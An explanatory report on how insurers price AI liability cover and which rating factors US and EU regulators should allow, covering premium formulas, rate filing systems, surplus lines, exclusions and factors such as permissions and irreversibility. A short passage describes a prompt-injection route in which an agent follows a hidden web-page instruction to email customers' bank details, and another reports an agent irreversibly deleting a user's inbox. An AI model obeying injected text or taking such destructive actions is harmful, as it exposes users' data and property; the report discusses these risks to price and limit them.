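# Which rating factors regulators should let insurers use when pricing AI deployments

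## How an AI liability premium is put together

AI liability insurance pays when an AI system harms someone and that person claims compensation from the business behind it. The harm may come from a refund policy that a chatbot made up, a hiring tool that screens out older applicants, or an automated bookkeeper that sends a client's money to a fraudster. The insurer pays the damages and the cost of the legal defence, up to an agreed limit, and some policies also cover the business's own losses. In return the business pays a premium. Any characteristic of the customer or its AI system that changes the premium is a rating factor, which regulators can allow, limit or forbid. There are few past AI liability claims to learn from, so a regulator judging a factor has to start with how it affects the premium calculation.

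### Who answers for the harm, and who buys the cover

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so courts attribute the harm it causes to the people or companies around it, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. For insurance, the main ones are the developer (or lab), which trains and supplies the model, and the deployer, which uses an AI system in its own business.

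Deployers are usually easier to hold liable than developers. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a Canadian case in which a tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger misled by its chatbot, because the airline was responsible for the information on its own website. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under a senior judge, took a similar view of English law in a non-binding statement of July 2026. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the panel concluded that a business stays responsible for its chatbot's false statements, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm that nobody could foresee. But the panel thought a developer more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms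 linked to autonomy of their systems*. A deployer may also pay first and recover later. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* gives an example from the statement in which a hospital trust stays liable to a patient for a defect in a diagnostic tool it bought, and then probably seeks a contribution from the tool's developer.

California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so developers and deployers can still blame each other (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). In the European Union, a new directive makes software and AI suppliers strictly liable for defective products, which means the injured person need not prove fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, but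 according to Product Law Perspective (2026), a later substantial modification or update can bring an older product under it.

These rules can be hard to apply when several companies' AI agents work together. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders or moving funds, with little human oversight. Srinivasan (2026) describes one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. The deployer may not know which agents acted for it, and without a log of each handoff, a court has little evidence for apportioning fault.

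Developers and software vendors also use contracts to cap what their customers can recover from them, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that these caps push the remaining risk down to deployers. This is partly why the typical buyer of AI cover is a deployer, though labs buy insurance too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of what an AI insurance market would need, reports that demand is strongest among technology firms, investor-backed companies and the financial, legal and medical professions.

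### From expected loss to premium

Every premium starts from the expected loss, which is what the insurer thinks the customer's claims will cost on average. Trout and colleagues build it from severity (the cost of an incident), probability (the chance of an incident per unit of use) and the amount of use. They then adjust for the system and its setting:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

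Insurers rarely calculate this from scratch for each customer. They choose an exposure base, the quantity they charge on, such as revenue or the number of agent actions. They set a base rate, the price per unit of exposure before any rating factor. Then they multiply by relativities. A relativity of 1.3 makes a customer's premium 30 percent higher than the base. System specification and sector in the formula above are relativities. The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses, such as brokers' commission and the cost of handling claims, which the rate they charge must also cover.

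The numbers in this example are invented. A retailer and a lender run the same customer-service agent, and each handles 500,000 conversations a year. For the retailer's kind of use, the insurer expects one claim in every five million conversations, at an average cost of $200,000, which is an expected loss of $40 per 1,000 conversations. The insurer has too little data to know whether the true figure is $20 or $80, and it also worries about many of its customers claiming at once, so it adds 20 percent and gets $48. Expenses take 30 percent of the premium and profit takes 10 percent, which leaves 60 percent for losses and the added margin. Dividing $48 by 0.6 gives a base rate of $80 per 1,000 conversations.

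The lender's agent answers questions about repayment terms and eligibility. Wrong answers on these topics cost more and are more likely to lead to a claim, so the insurer expects $100 of loss per 1,000 conversations. That is 2.5 times the retailer's figure, so the lender's relativity is 2.5.

| Invented example | Retailer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (thousands of conversations a year) | 500 | 500 |
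| Base rate per thousand | $80 | $80 |
| Relativity for industry | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Annual premium | $40,000 | $100,000 |

Multiplying the base rate is convenient but slightly unfair, because the base rate includes fixed expenses. If either policy costs the insurer $5,000 to issue, the lender pays 2.5 times that amount for the same paperwork. The insurer can avoid this by charging fixed costs as a flat fee, and a regulator can ask whether it has done so.

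The premium includes a margin for accumulation risk, the risk that many customers claim at once, which average claims don't show. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 such retailers, each with a one-in-ten chance of a $200,000 claim in any year. If their failures are independent, the insurer sees about 100 claims a year, costing around $20 million. Now suppose they all rely on one model, and there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a fault that affects them all. The average is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $200 million in the other. It has to hold capital against that year, and the margin pays for the return that whoever supplies the capital wants.

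Trout and colleagues cite figures showing that three companies account for more than 80 percent of the foundation models (the general-purpose models underneath most AI products) that businesses deploy. They judge accumulation risk low or manageable for now but expect that to change quickly. In the meantime, they suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would reduce the loading but leave deployers with the risk they can do least to control. They acknowledge that the exclusion would also be hard to enforce, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a deployer's faulty configuration.

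Relativities divide the total cost among customers, and they also reduce adverse selection, in which riskier customers buy more cover because the price does not reflect their risk. Suppose the insurer covers equal numbers of these retailers and lenders and charges them all one price. It needs $70,000 from each. The retailers are overpaying by $30,000, so many go without cover or switch to a cheaper insurer. The lenders stay because they are charged less than their risk requires. Soon the insurer is collecting $70,000 for policies that need $100,000. Raising the price for everyone who remains repeats the problem, because the more careful lenders then overpay.

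Moral hazard arises after the sale. A lender that pays staff to check its agent's answers bears the full cost of the checking, but once it is insured, much of the saving in claims goes to the insurer, so it has less reason to keep the staff. A deductible, which leaves the first part of each loss with the customer, restores some of the incentive. So does a lower relativity for customers who keep the safeguard, provided the insurer can tell who does. According to CSIS, the most basic weakness of the AI insurance market is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they claim exist. Cyber insurers have had a similar problem. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by a former executive of a cyber insurance firm, describes applicants who said they used multi-factor authentication but often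 had not deployed it properly.

### Rating, underwriting and the timing of claims

Insurers use rating to set the price and underwriting to decide whether to accept a customer and on what terms: the limit, the deductible, the exclusions, and any safeguards the customer must keep in place. An underwriter of AI agents might ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that executes trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both may use the same model and hold the same certificate, but the legal exposure and the size of a possible loss differ greatly.

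An insurer can use an applicant's answer to set the price or to limit or refuse coverage. If a lender uses an AI agent to handle loans, the insurer might charge 2.5 times the base rate, charge the ordinary rate but exclude claims about lending decisions, or refuse to insure the lender. A rule that governs only pricing therefore leaves the insurer two other ways to act on the same fact.

The terms also determine which year's policy pays. Occurrence cover pays for harm that happens during the policy period, however late the claim arrives. Claims-made cover pays for claims first made during the policy period, usually excluding those that arise from errors made before a set date. If the lender's agent misstates loan terms in 2027 and borrowers sue in 2029, the 2027 insurer pays under occurrence cover and the 2029 insurer pays under claims-made cover.

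The occurrence insurer has to guess in 2027 what courts will award years later, with little case law to go on. A claims-made insurer forecasts one year of incoming claims and can reprice at each renewal. But by 2029 the lender may have replaced both the model and the safeguards, so a claims-made insurer whose rating factors describe the current system is partly pricing claims that an older one caused.

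### The market in late 2026

Most insurance against AI harm comes from policies that don't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick notes that a cyber policy may cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions policy (professional liability cover for technology firms) may cover a software failure. Insurers call this silent cover. The wording neither includes nor excludes the risk, and the premium includes no charge for it. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells explicit AI cover, so the exact share deserves some caution, but the existence of silent cover is not in dispute. In effect, such a policy has an AI relativity of 1.0, whatever AI systems the customer runs.

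Insurers have begun to write the risk out. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, issued three main exclusions for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) summarises them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (libel, for example) from a general liability policy where generative AI is involved.
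- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

The wording is broad. CG 40 48, whose full text is the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and able to create content or responses. Trout and colleagues object that this groups a program that drafts text with an agent that acts. The words "arising out of" are also broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job; a later claim on that project could fall within the broadest form. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute"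 exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. No leading court decision has yet settled how far such clauses go.

Filing counts can overstate how many customers have lost cover. Rosanes reports a count of 4,078 state-level filing records by July 31, 2026, with 2,369 in force, and state regulators have approved most requests. But one insurer can produce many records, and insurers don't have to use a form that is in force. Underwriters often hold such forms in reserve and attach them case by case, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions in that analysis were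 for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a first policy's limit has been used up.

A few firms sell cover that names AI explicitly, and their limits are small:

- Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model, with underwriters at the London market Lloyd's carrying the risk. The insurer Chaucer pairs that policy with $10 million of cyber cover and sets rules in advance for which policy pays, as Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports.
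- Testudo, also with Lloyd's backing, offers US companies up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. It planned its claims-made policy for businesses that use other firms' generative AI, and left developers out.
- Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists what triggers it, including an agent that exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. It covers the customer's own losses, such as misdirected payments, as well as claims by others. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, notes that brokers will sell it on a non-admitted basis, which puts it largely outside state control of rates and policy forms.
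- Munich Re pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed threshold, and AIUC certifies a system before insuring it.

Other insurers add AI wording to existing policies. CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026, and Corgi sells an AI add-on to its cyber and professional policies. CSIS finds that the highest limits for dedicated AI coverage across the market are $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much.

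Few of these AI-specific questions affect the price most customers pay. Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". In the much larger ordinary market, it reports, a technology company can add AI wording to a standard errors and omissions policy without any assessment of how its model behaves. The insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and prior claims, as it would for a payroll program. Industry would help distinguish a retailer from a lender, but on these factors two lenders of equal size with clean records would pay the same premium, even if one's agent reads out branch opening hours and the other's approves loans.

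## What regulators can control, and the tests a factor should pass

A regulator's power to act when two lenders pay the same premium for very different AI agents depends on where the lenders are, how big they are and what kind of insurer sold them the policy. In the United States, the states regulate insurance under the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which opposes federal AI laws that would weaken this arrangement.

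### The rate standard and the filing systems

Under state rate laws, rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The Arizona Legislature's *Rate standards* defines all three terms. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high underwriting profit for the class of business, or if it includes expenses that are unreasonably high for the service. It is inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses. These two terms concern how much the insurer collects in total, while unfair discrimination concerns price differences between customers, so it governs rating factors. Under Arizona's definition, a price difference is lawful if it reflects differences in expected losses or expenses "with reasonable accuracy".

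This standard is permissive because it requires only that the price follow the cost, even if the customer can't change the characteristic and charging for it makes no one more careful. For AI, the difficulty is showing "reasonable accuracy". If an insurer charges lenders 2.5 times the retailer's rate based on a few claims, neither the insurer nor a regulator who objects can show whether 2.5 is closer to the truth than 1.5 or 4.

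Arizona also presumes that rates are not excessive where insurers compete. To overturn this presumption, the state's insurance director must hold a hearing and consider the number of insurers, their market shares, the spread of their rates and how easily others could enter the market. Few insurers sell dedicated AI cover, but new ones keep entering, so a hearing could uphold the presumption or overturn it.

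States also differ in when the regulator sees a rate. The NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025) sorts them into several systems, of which these are the main four:

| System | When the insurer can use a new rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After approval, or after a set period with no refusal | California, most personal and commercial lines |
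| File and use | After filing; the regulator can disapprove later | Texas, most lines |
| Use and file | Before filing, which must follow by a deadline | Arizona, most lines |
| No file | At once, but the insurer keeps records for inspection | Virginia, large commercial risks |

Prior approval gives a regulator the most control over a factor, because the insurer cannot charge for it until the regulator agrees or the review period ends. Under file and use, the factor may already be in customers' premiums by the time anyone questions it. Under modified prior approval, a hybrid in the NAIC's definitions, the insurer needs approval to change a relativity but only has to file a change that reflects its own loss experience. At the other extreme, Missouri takes commercial property and casualty filings for information only and neither reviews nor approves them.

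Large customers often fall outside these systems. Between 1998 and 2001, more than half the states exempted "sophisticated" commercial buyers and their insurers from the ordinary rate and form filing rules, according to NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers that favours such exemptions. The laws define these buyers by measures such as premium, revenue, number of employees and whether they retain a risk manager. Some thresholds are low. Louisiana requires only an informational filing once a business pays $10,000 a year in premiums, according to the NAIC. The hypothetical retailer in the previous section pays four times that for AI cover alone. New Hampshire exempts whole lines, including employment practices liability, the line under which a claim over a biased hiring tool would usually fall.

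The reasoning is that a company with a risk manager can look after itself. This holds for the buyer but is weaker for a borrower whom the lender's agent has misled. The borrower had no part in the negotiation and loses out if the insurer charged too little and cannot pay.

### Surplus lines and the approval of exclusions

Surplus lines insurers cover risks that admitted insurers turn down. According to the NAIC's *Surplus Lines Producer Licenses* (2025), their rates and policy forms are generally not regulated. State guaranty funds, which pay claims when an admitted insurer fails, do not protect their customers.

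Most states require a broker to make a "diligent search" of the admitted market before placing surplus lines cover, and the most common standard is refusals from three admitted insurers. But 22 states let the commissioner keep an "export list" of coverages that brokers can place without searching. Federal law also waives the search, in every state, for a buyer that has a qualified risk manager, paid more than $100,000 in commercial premiums over the past year and meets one test of size, such as having more than 500 employees or annual revenue above $50 million. The revenue figure is before adjustments for inflation, the latest of which raised three of the size thresholds by 22.7 percent from January 2025 (the NAIC's *Exempt Commercial Purchaser Requirements* (2024)). For the federal waiver to apply, the broker must disclose that the admitted market may offer more protection, and the buyer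 must then ask for surplus lines cover in writing.

Much of the cover that names AI explicitly is sold through surplus lines insurers, which a customer's own state generally does not license or supervise. Armilla discloses on its website that its products are sold this way, and Cowbell's are too. Testudo sells through Lloyd's, whose syndicates are part of the US surplus lines market as AM Best's *US Surplus Lines* (2025) defines it. Testudo's limit has risen to $9.25 million per customer since Atrium and QBE joined its backers. So a state often cannot veto the rating factors used by the insurers that ask the most detailed questions about a customer's AI.

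Commissioners control the wording of admitted policies. According to an April 23, 2026 report in The Information, cited by CSIS, states had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurance groups had filed requests, most using the ISO templates, and approval varied widely from state to state. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so.

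Each approval of an exclusion still matters for rating, because a customer with an exclusion is outside the rating plan for AI and no rule about factors can help it. The exclusions should also make it easier for a broker who needs three refusals to satisfy the diligent search requirement. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber. CSIS concedes that recent launches give this argument some support. But if that market grows in surplus lines, state rate law will barely apply to it.

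### California's list and Europe's ban on approval

California went much further for car insurance with Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988. According to the text on FindLaw, an insurer must base the premium first on the driver's safety record, then on annual mileage, then on years of driving experience. Other factors come last, and only if the commissioner adopts them by regulation and they have a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss". The regulations also set each factor's weight. Because "the use of any criterion without approval shall constitute unfair discrimination", a California car insurer breaks the law by using an unapproved factor even if it tracks cost perfectly, whereas Arizona allows a factor if it tracks cost.

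The ranking was hard to apply. The California Department of Insurance's *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors* found that there had never been a generally accepted way to measure a factor's weight, and that Proposition 103 did not supply one. Regulators who copied the approach for AI would need to develop such a measure. They would also have to rank the factors by importance before there were enough claims to know the right order, whereas Proposition 103 applied to auto insurance, which already had decades of accident records.

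In the EU, by contrast, Article 181 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Non-life insurance*, forbids member states to require prior approval or systematic notification of premium scales or policy conditions. A state can ask to see policy conditions case by case to check that they comply with its insurance contract law, but it cannot make this a condition of doing business. If it makes a type of insurance compulsory, it can require insurers to submit the policy conditions in advance, though this exception does not mention premium scales. It can require approval of premium increases only as part of a general system of price control.

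A European supervisor therefore cannot put an AI rating plan through a process like California's. However, Article 181 restricts approval in advance, which is different from a legislature forbidding a particular factor by law.

### Where a strict rule sends the customers

Suppose a state considers a relativity of 2.5 for lenders too high and caps it at 1.5. The lender in the earlier example now pays $60,000 for a policy on which the insurer needs $100,000. The insurer could recover the difference from retailers by raising the base rate. The cap protects nobody if the insurer instead declines the lender, attaches an AI exclusion, or leaves the broker to find a surplus lines insurer that will charge the full $100,000.

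A large enough lender can also get around rules on rating factors by setting up a captive. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform liability since the 2010s, according to CSIS, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes captives as a way to fill the gaps that AI exclusions leave, for instance by paying when several ordinary policies each exclude the same event. A captive's premium moves from one part of a corporate group to another, so rules on rating factors have little effect on it. Whether an injured person gets paid then depends largely on how much capital the group put in, unless the captive has passed some of the risk to reinsurers.

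AM Best lists homeowners' insurance among the segments behind recent growth in surplus lines, so even household cover can leave the admitted market. But AM Best links that growth to economic turbulence after the pandemic, which makes it weak evidence of how customers would respond to rate rules. Business buyers of AI cover could move more easily, because much of that cover is already in surplus lines.

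One power that works better against this kind of leakage is a mandate to carry insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for mandatory liability cover for AI companies, modeled on nuclear power. A law that requires insurance can also set the minimum limit, the permitted exclusions, and whether a captive or a surplus lines policy qualifies. That gives a legislature influence over parts of the market where a commissioner has no rate authority. But a mandate also gives insurers a veto over who can deploy AI, which is dangerous while total insurance capacity is as small as it is now.

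Regulators can also demand information through a data call, which requires insurers to report on their business in a standard form. The NAIC gathered similar information between November 2024 and January 2025, when it surveyed 93 health insurers about their own use of AI. Regulators could ask liability insurers for their AI claims and the rating factors of the customers involved, since no single insurer has enough of this data to be useful. They can get some information even on surplus lines, because many states make brokers report the coverage they place there. CSIS proposes a simpler first step, which is to compile a national map of approved exclusions from filings the states already hold.

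Conduct rules govern how insurers sell a policy, not what they charge for it. In July 2019 Lloyd's directed its syndicates to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, with the requirement phased in from January 2020. CSIS wants American insurers to do the same for AI in each line of insurance. Some would respond by adding exclusions, as happened with cyber. But a lender that knows its policy excludes AI can buy separate cover, which it would not do if it wrongly believed it was already insured.

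### Six tests for a rating factor

Under the legal standard, a regulator asks only whether a factor tracks cost. The actuarial profession has a longer list of questions in Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12 (ASOP 12), which guides US actuaries when they sort customers into risk classes. The Actuarial Standards Board adopted the first version in 1989 and revised it in 2005. A further proposed revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, was open for comment until May 2024. The standard binds actuaries, but the law overrides it where the two conflict. Most of the tests below start from the proposed revision, and the ones about care and incentives go beyond it.

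1. *Does it predict loss?* The draft asks for a rational explanation of why a characteristic goes with higher losses, one that is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". It does not ask the actuary to prove causation. Where clear evidence is lacking, the actuary can choose characteristics on professional judgement. Nearly every AI factor would come in through that exception today, so a regulator should ask what the judgement rests on and when claims data will replace it. The draft also tells actuaries to allow for overlap between characteristics. Revenue and headcount both measure size, for example, and a plan that loads for both may charge twice for one thing.

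2. *Can the insurer verify it?* The draft's illustration is that "blindness" may not be objectively determinable, while vision corrected to no better than 20/100 is closer to a verifiable fact. For AI, "highly autonomous agent" is like the first. "Agent can send payments above $500 without a person's approval" is like the second, because someone can look it up in the system's settings. Cyber insurers' trouble with multi-factor authentication is a warning about relying on questionnaires.

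3. *Is it hard to game?* The draft treats this together with verification, but they can come apart. If the premium depends on the number of conversations, a deployer can set its agent to keep one conversation open all day. The count will be perfectly accurate and the risk will be the same as before.

4. *Can the customer change it?* A lender can have staff confirm each loan decision. It cannot stop being a lender. A factor that customers cannot change can still divide costs correctly and prevent adverse selection, so a failure here is no reason to ban it. It does mean the factor will do nothing for safety, and an insurer should not defend it on those grounds.

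5. *Does it reward care?* Some changes lower the premium without making anyone safer. Suppose deployers that keep few logs turn out to have fewer successful claims against them, because injured people cannot prove what the agent did. "Keeps few logs" would then predict the insurer's losses, and the insurer could verify it. A discount for it would pay customers to destroy evidence. The regulator has to look at harm here, since the insurer's interest stops at claims.

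6. *Does it stand in for a forbidden trait?* The buyers are businesses, so race or sex enters at one remove, through the people who own the business or the people it serves. An insurer might charge more where an agent deals with customers in Spanish, on the theory that models make more mistakes outside English. The surcharge would fall on businesses with Spanish-speaking customers whether or not their own agent makes more mistakes. Charging for the agent's measured error rate, where one exists, gets at the same risk without the stand-in. State legislators are moving in this direction: NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model law from their national council on insurance, defines proxy discrimination and treats it as unfair discrimination in every kind of insurance. It has force only where a state enacts it.

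The tests will sometimes conflict. A customer's industry predicts loss and is easy to verify, but the customer can't change it. Regulators who care most about fairness will be tempted to prohibit factors like this.

### What happens when a regulator bans a valid factor

Suppose there are 1,000 lenders, again with invented numbers. In 800 of them the agent only answers questions, and the insurer needs $20,000 a year from each to cover losses and expenses. In the other 200 the agent approves loans, and the insurer needs $80,000 a year from each. A single large claim could ruin a lender, so each would pay more than the insurer needs. Half of the 800 would pay up to $30,000, the other half up to $38,000, and the 200 up to $90,000.

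The regulator now forbids insurers from asking what the agent does. Insurers must then charge everyone the same price, which has to cover the average cost of the customers who still buy insurance.

| | Agent answers questions | Agent approves loans | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor allowed | 800 buy | 200 buy | $20,000 and $80,000 |
| Factor banned | 800 are offered cover | 200 are offered cover | $32,000 |
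| After the first 400 leave | 400 are offered cover | 200 are offered cover | $40,000 |
| After the rest leave | None buy | 200 buy | $80,000 |

At $32,000, the price is too high for half of the safer lenders. Once they leave, the average cost rises to $40,000, which is too high for the other half. The 200 riskier lenders then pay what they paid before the ban, and the 800 safer lenders, which would have bought cover at $20,000, have none.

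Economists worked out the theory behind this in the 1970s, but actuaries had encountered the problem long before. The Actuarial Standards Board cites the assessment societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that did not vary with age.

The spiral depends on how much the safer lenders will pay, though. If all 800 would pay up to $38,000, the price settles at $32,000 and everybody stays. Each safer lender then pays $12,000 more than its own cost and each riskier one $48,000 less, so the ban moves $9.6 million a year from the safer group to the riskier one. A regulator can have decent reasons for wanting this transfer. The people an AI system harms are often not parties to the policy. If the 200 riskier lenders would pay no more than $60,000, accurate prices would leave them running loan agents without insurance, and a borrower with a claim against a lender that has no money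 would get nothing. Pooling keeps those lenders insured. It also limits the harm if the insurer has misjudged their risk, and with so few claims their true cost could easily be $40,000 rather than $80,000. Where insurance is compulsory, the safer lenders cannot leave, so the main efficiency objection to pooling is much weaker.

A mandate does not fix moral hazard. Suppose a lender in the riskier group could pay staff $15,000 a year to sign off on every approval, and that this would reduce its expected cost to $20,000. If insurers can use the factor, the lender's premium falls by $60,000, so it hires the staff. If insurers must charge everyone the same price, its premium doesn't change, so it doesn't hire them. Across 200 such lenders, that wastes $9 million a year, and more borrowers get hurt.

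A middle course is to cap the relativity at 2.0. The insurer then breaks even at $26,667 for the safer lenders and $53,333 for the riskier ones. All 800 safer lenders stay, including those who would pay at most $30,000, and the riskier lenders stay even if their limit is $60,000. Signing off approvals still saves a lender $26,667 and costs it $15,000. In real markets there may be no cap that achieves all of this, and a cap set too low brings back all the problems of a ban. Still, limiting how much a factor can count is often better than forbidding it, particularly when nobody is sure how much it should count.

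### How cyber insurers priced without loss data

Insurers have been in this position before, with cyber cover. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) studied how US insurers wrote and priced that cover, including their rate schedules. In a presentation on the project, Romanosky and colleagues gave an estimate of about $2 billion a year in premiums for the market at the time.

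They found a "surprising variation" in how sophisticated the pricing was, according to the abstract of an early version of their paper, reproduced in Schneier (2017), *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted for the customer's revenue or assets, industry, and standard policy terms such as the limit and the retention (similar to a deductible). Only the more sophisticated plans used information about the customer's security controls, which insurers collected through questionnaires.

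Today's AI market looks much the same. The cyber study shows that insurers will sell a policy and file rates for it well before anyone can estimate good relativities. It also shows that insurers start with the factors that are easy to collect, which mostly measure the customer's size. The study examined the content of policies and rate schedules, so it cannot settle whether insurers that asked about security controls predicted claims any better than those that charged flat rates. Regulators of AI insurance should want insurers to keep records that could settle that question.

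### Allow, allow with conditions, prohibit

Six tests need not produce a complicated ruling. A regulator can sort factors under three verdicts.

Regulators should allow a factor when evidence or a clear mechanism links it to loss, the insurer can verify it at reasonable cost, customers can't easily game it, and it neither stands in for a forbidden trait nor rewards concealment. It doesn't have to be something customers can change. A customer's industry could qualify, since the lender's higher price reflects a real difference in cost and banning the factor could drive the retailers away.

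The verdict should be *allow with conditions* when the link to loss is plausible but unproven, or when the factor is sound but usually measured badly. This will be the usual verdict for AI in the next few years. A cap on the relativity limits the harm if the insurer has guessed wrong. A precise definition and a right to inspect make the factor verifiable. The insurer should also have to record claims against each level of the factor and, by a fixed date, either produce results or stop using it.

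Regulators should *prohibit* a factor when it acts as a proxy for a forbidden trait and the insurer could measure the risk more directly, when no one can verify it, or when it gives customers a financial reason to hide harm. The prohibition has to cover underwriting and exclusions as well as price, or the insurer can refuse the businesses it may no longer surcharge.

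## Use case, autonomy and volume of use

An insurer that knows only that a customer is a lender cannot tell whether the customer's agent reads out opening hours or approves loans. The insurer also has to ask what the agent does, what it has access to and how often it acts. There is little data on the costs associated with these factors, and the most detailed study so far uses simulated customers.

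### Sector

The same mistake costs more in some industries than in others. Trout and colleagues rate financial services as riskier than retail inventory management because an agent's error in finance can bring regulatory action, claims for breach of fiduciary duty and market losses. An insurer can verify a customer's sector from licences and accounts at almost no cost.

An industry code describes an agent poorly when a business uses the agent outside its main trade. For example, a department store with its own credit card may use an agent to explain interest charges, but the store's industry code is retail. Insurers should classify agents by task where they can and use the industry code otherwise.

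Sector also overlaps with other rating factors. Suppose the relativity of 2.5 for lenders is the average of two equal groups, with invented figures of 1.5 for agents that answer questions and 3.5 for agents that approve loans. If the insurer then adds a factor of 2.33 for loan approval (3.5 divided by 1.5) but leaves the sector relativity at 2.5, a lender whose agent approves loans pays 5.8 times the base rate when its risk justifies 3.5 times. Regulators should let insurers use sector, but require them to recalculate its relativities whenever they add a factor that measures some of the same risk.

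### Permissions, and the money and data within reach

An agent's permissions are what its software account lets it do, such as reading customer records, sending email or making payments. They limit the size of a loss. An agent without permission to make payments cannot send money to a fraudster, though it might still persuade an employee to do so. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* notes that potential losses grow once agents execute trades or approve transactions.

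Permissions also affect how likely a loss is, because some combinations let an outsider take control. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reading non-public data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An agent with all three can read a web page containing a hidden instruction and follow it, looking up a customer's bank details and emailing them to whoever wrote the page. Shopping agents tend to need all three, since they read sellers' pages, hold payment details and place orders. *Banks Warn AI Shopping Bots Raise Scam, Fraud and Data-Privacy Risks* (Howcroft, 2026) names NatWest and Bank of America among the banks giving this warning.

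The insurer can check permissions in the system's access settings. It should check the account the agent actually uses, because an agent described as a scheduling assistant may run under a manager's login and have the manager's authority to approve invoices. A deployer could also satisfy the rule of two on paper by splitting one agent into two that pass messages to each other, so the rating rule has to treat connected agents as one.

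The money and data an agent can reach affect the size of a loss more directly. An insurer can measure them by the agent's payment limits and the number of customer records it can open. A limit per payment isn't enough, because an agent that can pay out $500 at a time, 1,000 times a day, can lose $500,000 before anyone checks the next morning. The relativity should level off around the policy limit. If the policy pays at most $1 million, an agent with access to $50 million costs the insurer little more than one with access to $5 million.

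Regulators should allow both factors. Each has a clear link to loss, and the insurer can look up the facts. A deployer can also reduce the possible harm by removing permissions its agent doesn't need.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

When an agent deletes a file, having a backup makes the result an inconvenience rather than a loss. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward.

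Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a study of how to price agents' actions, score each kind of action for irreversibility. These are some of their values:

| Action | Irreversibility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0 |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Delete, with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
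| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

The values are judgements, and Xu and colleagues expect users to change them where backups or approval steps make an action easier to undo. The high score for messages matters for liability cover because a borrower may sign a loan before the lender corrects a false statement about its terms.

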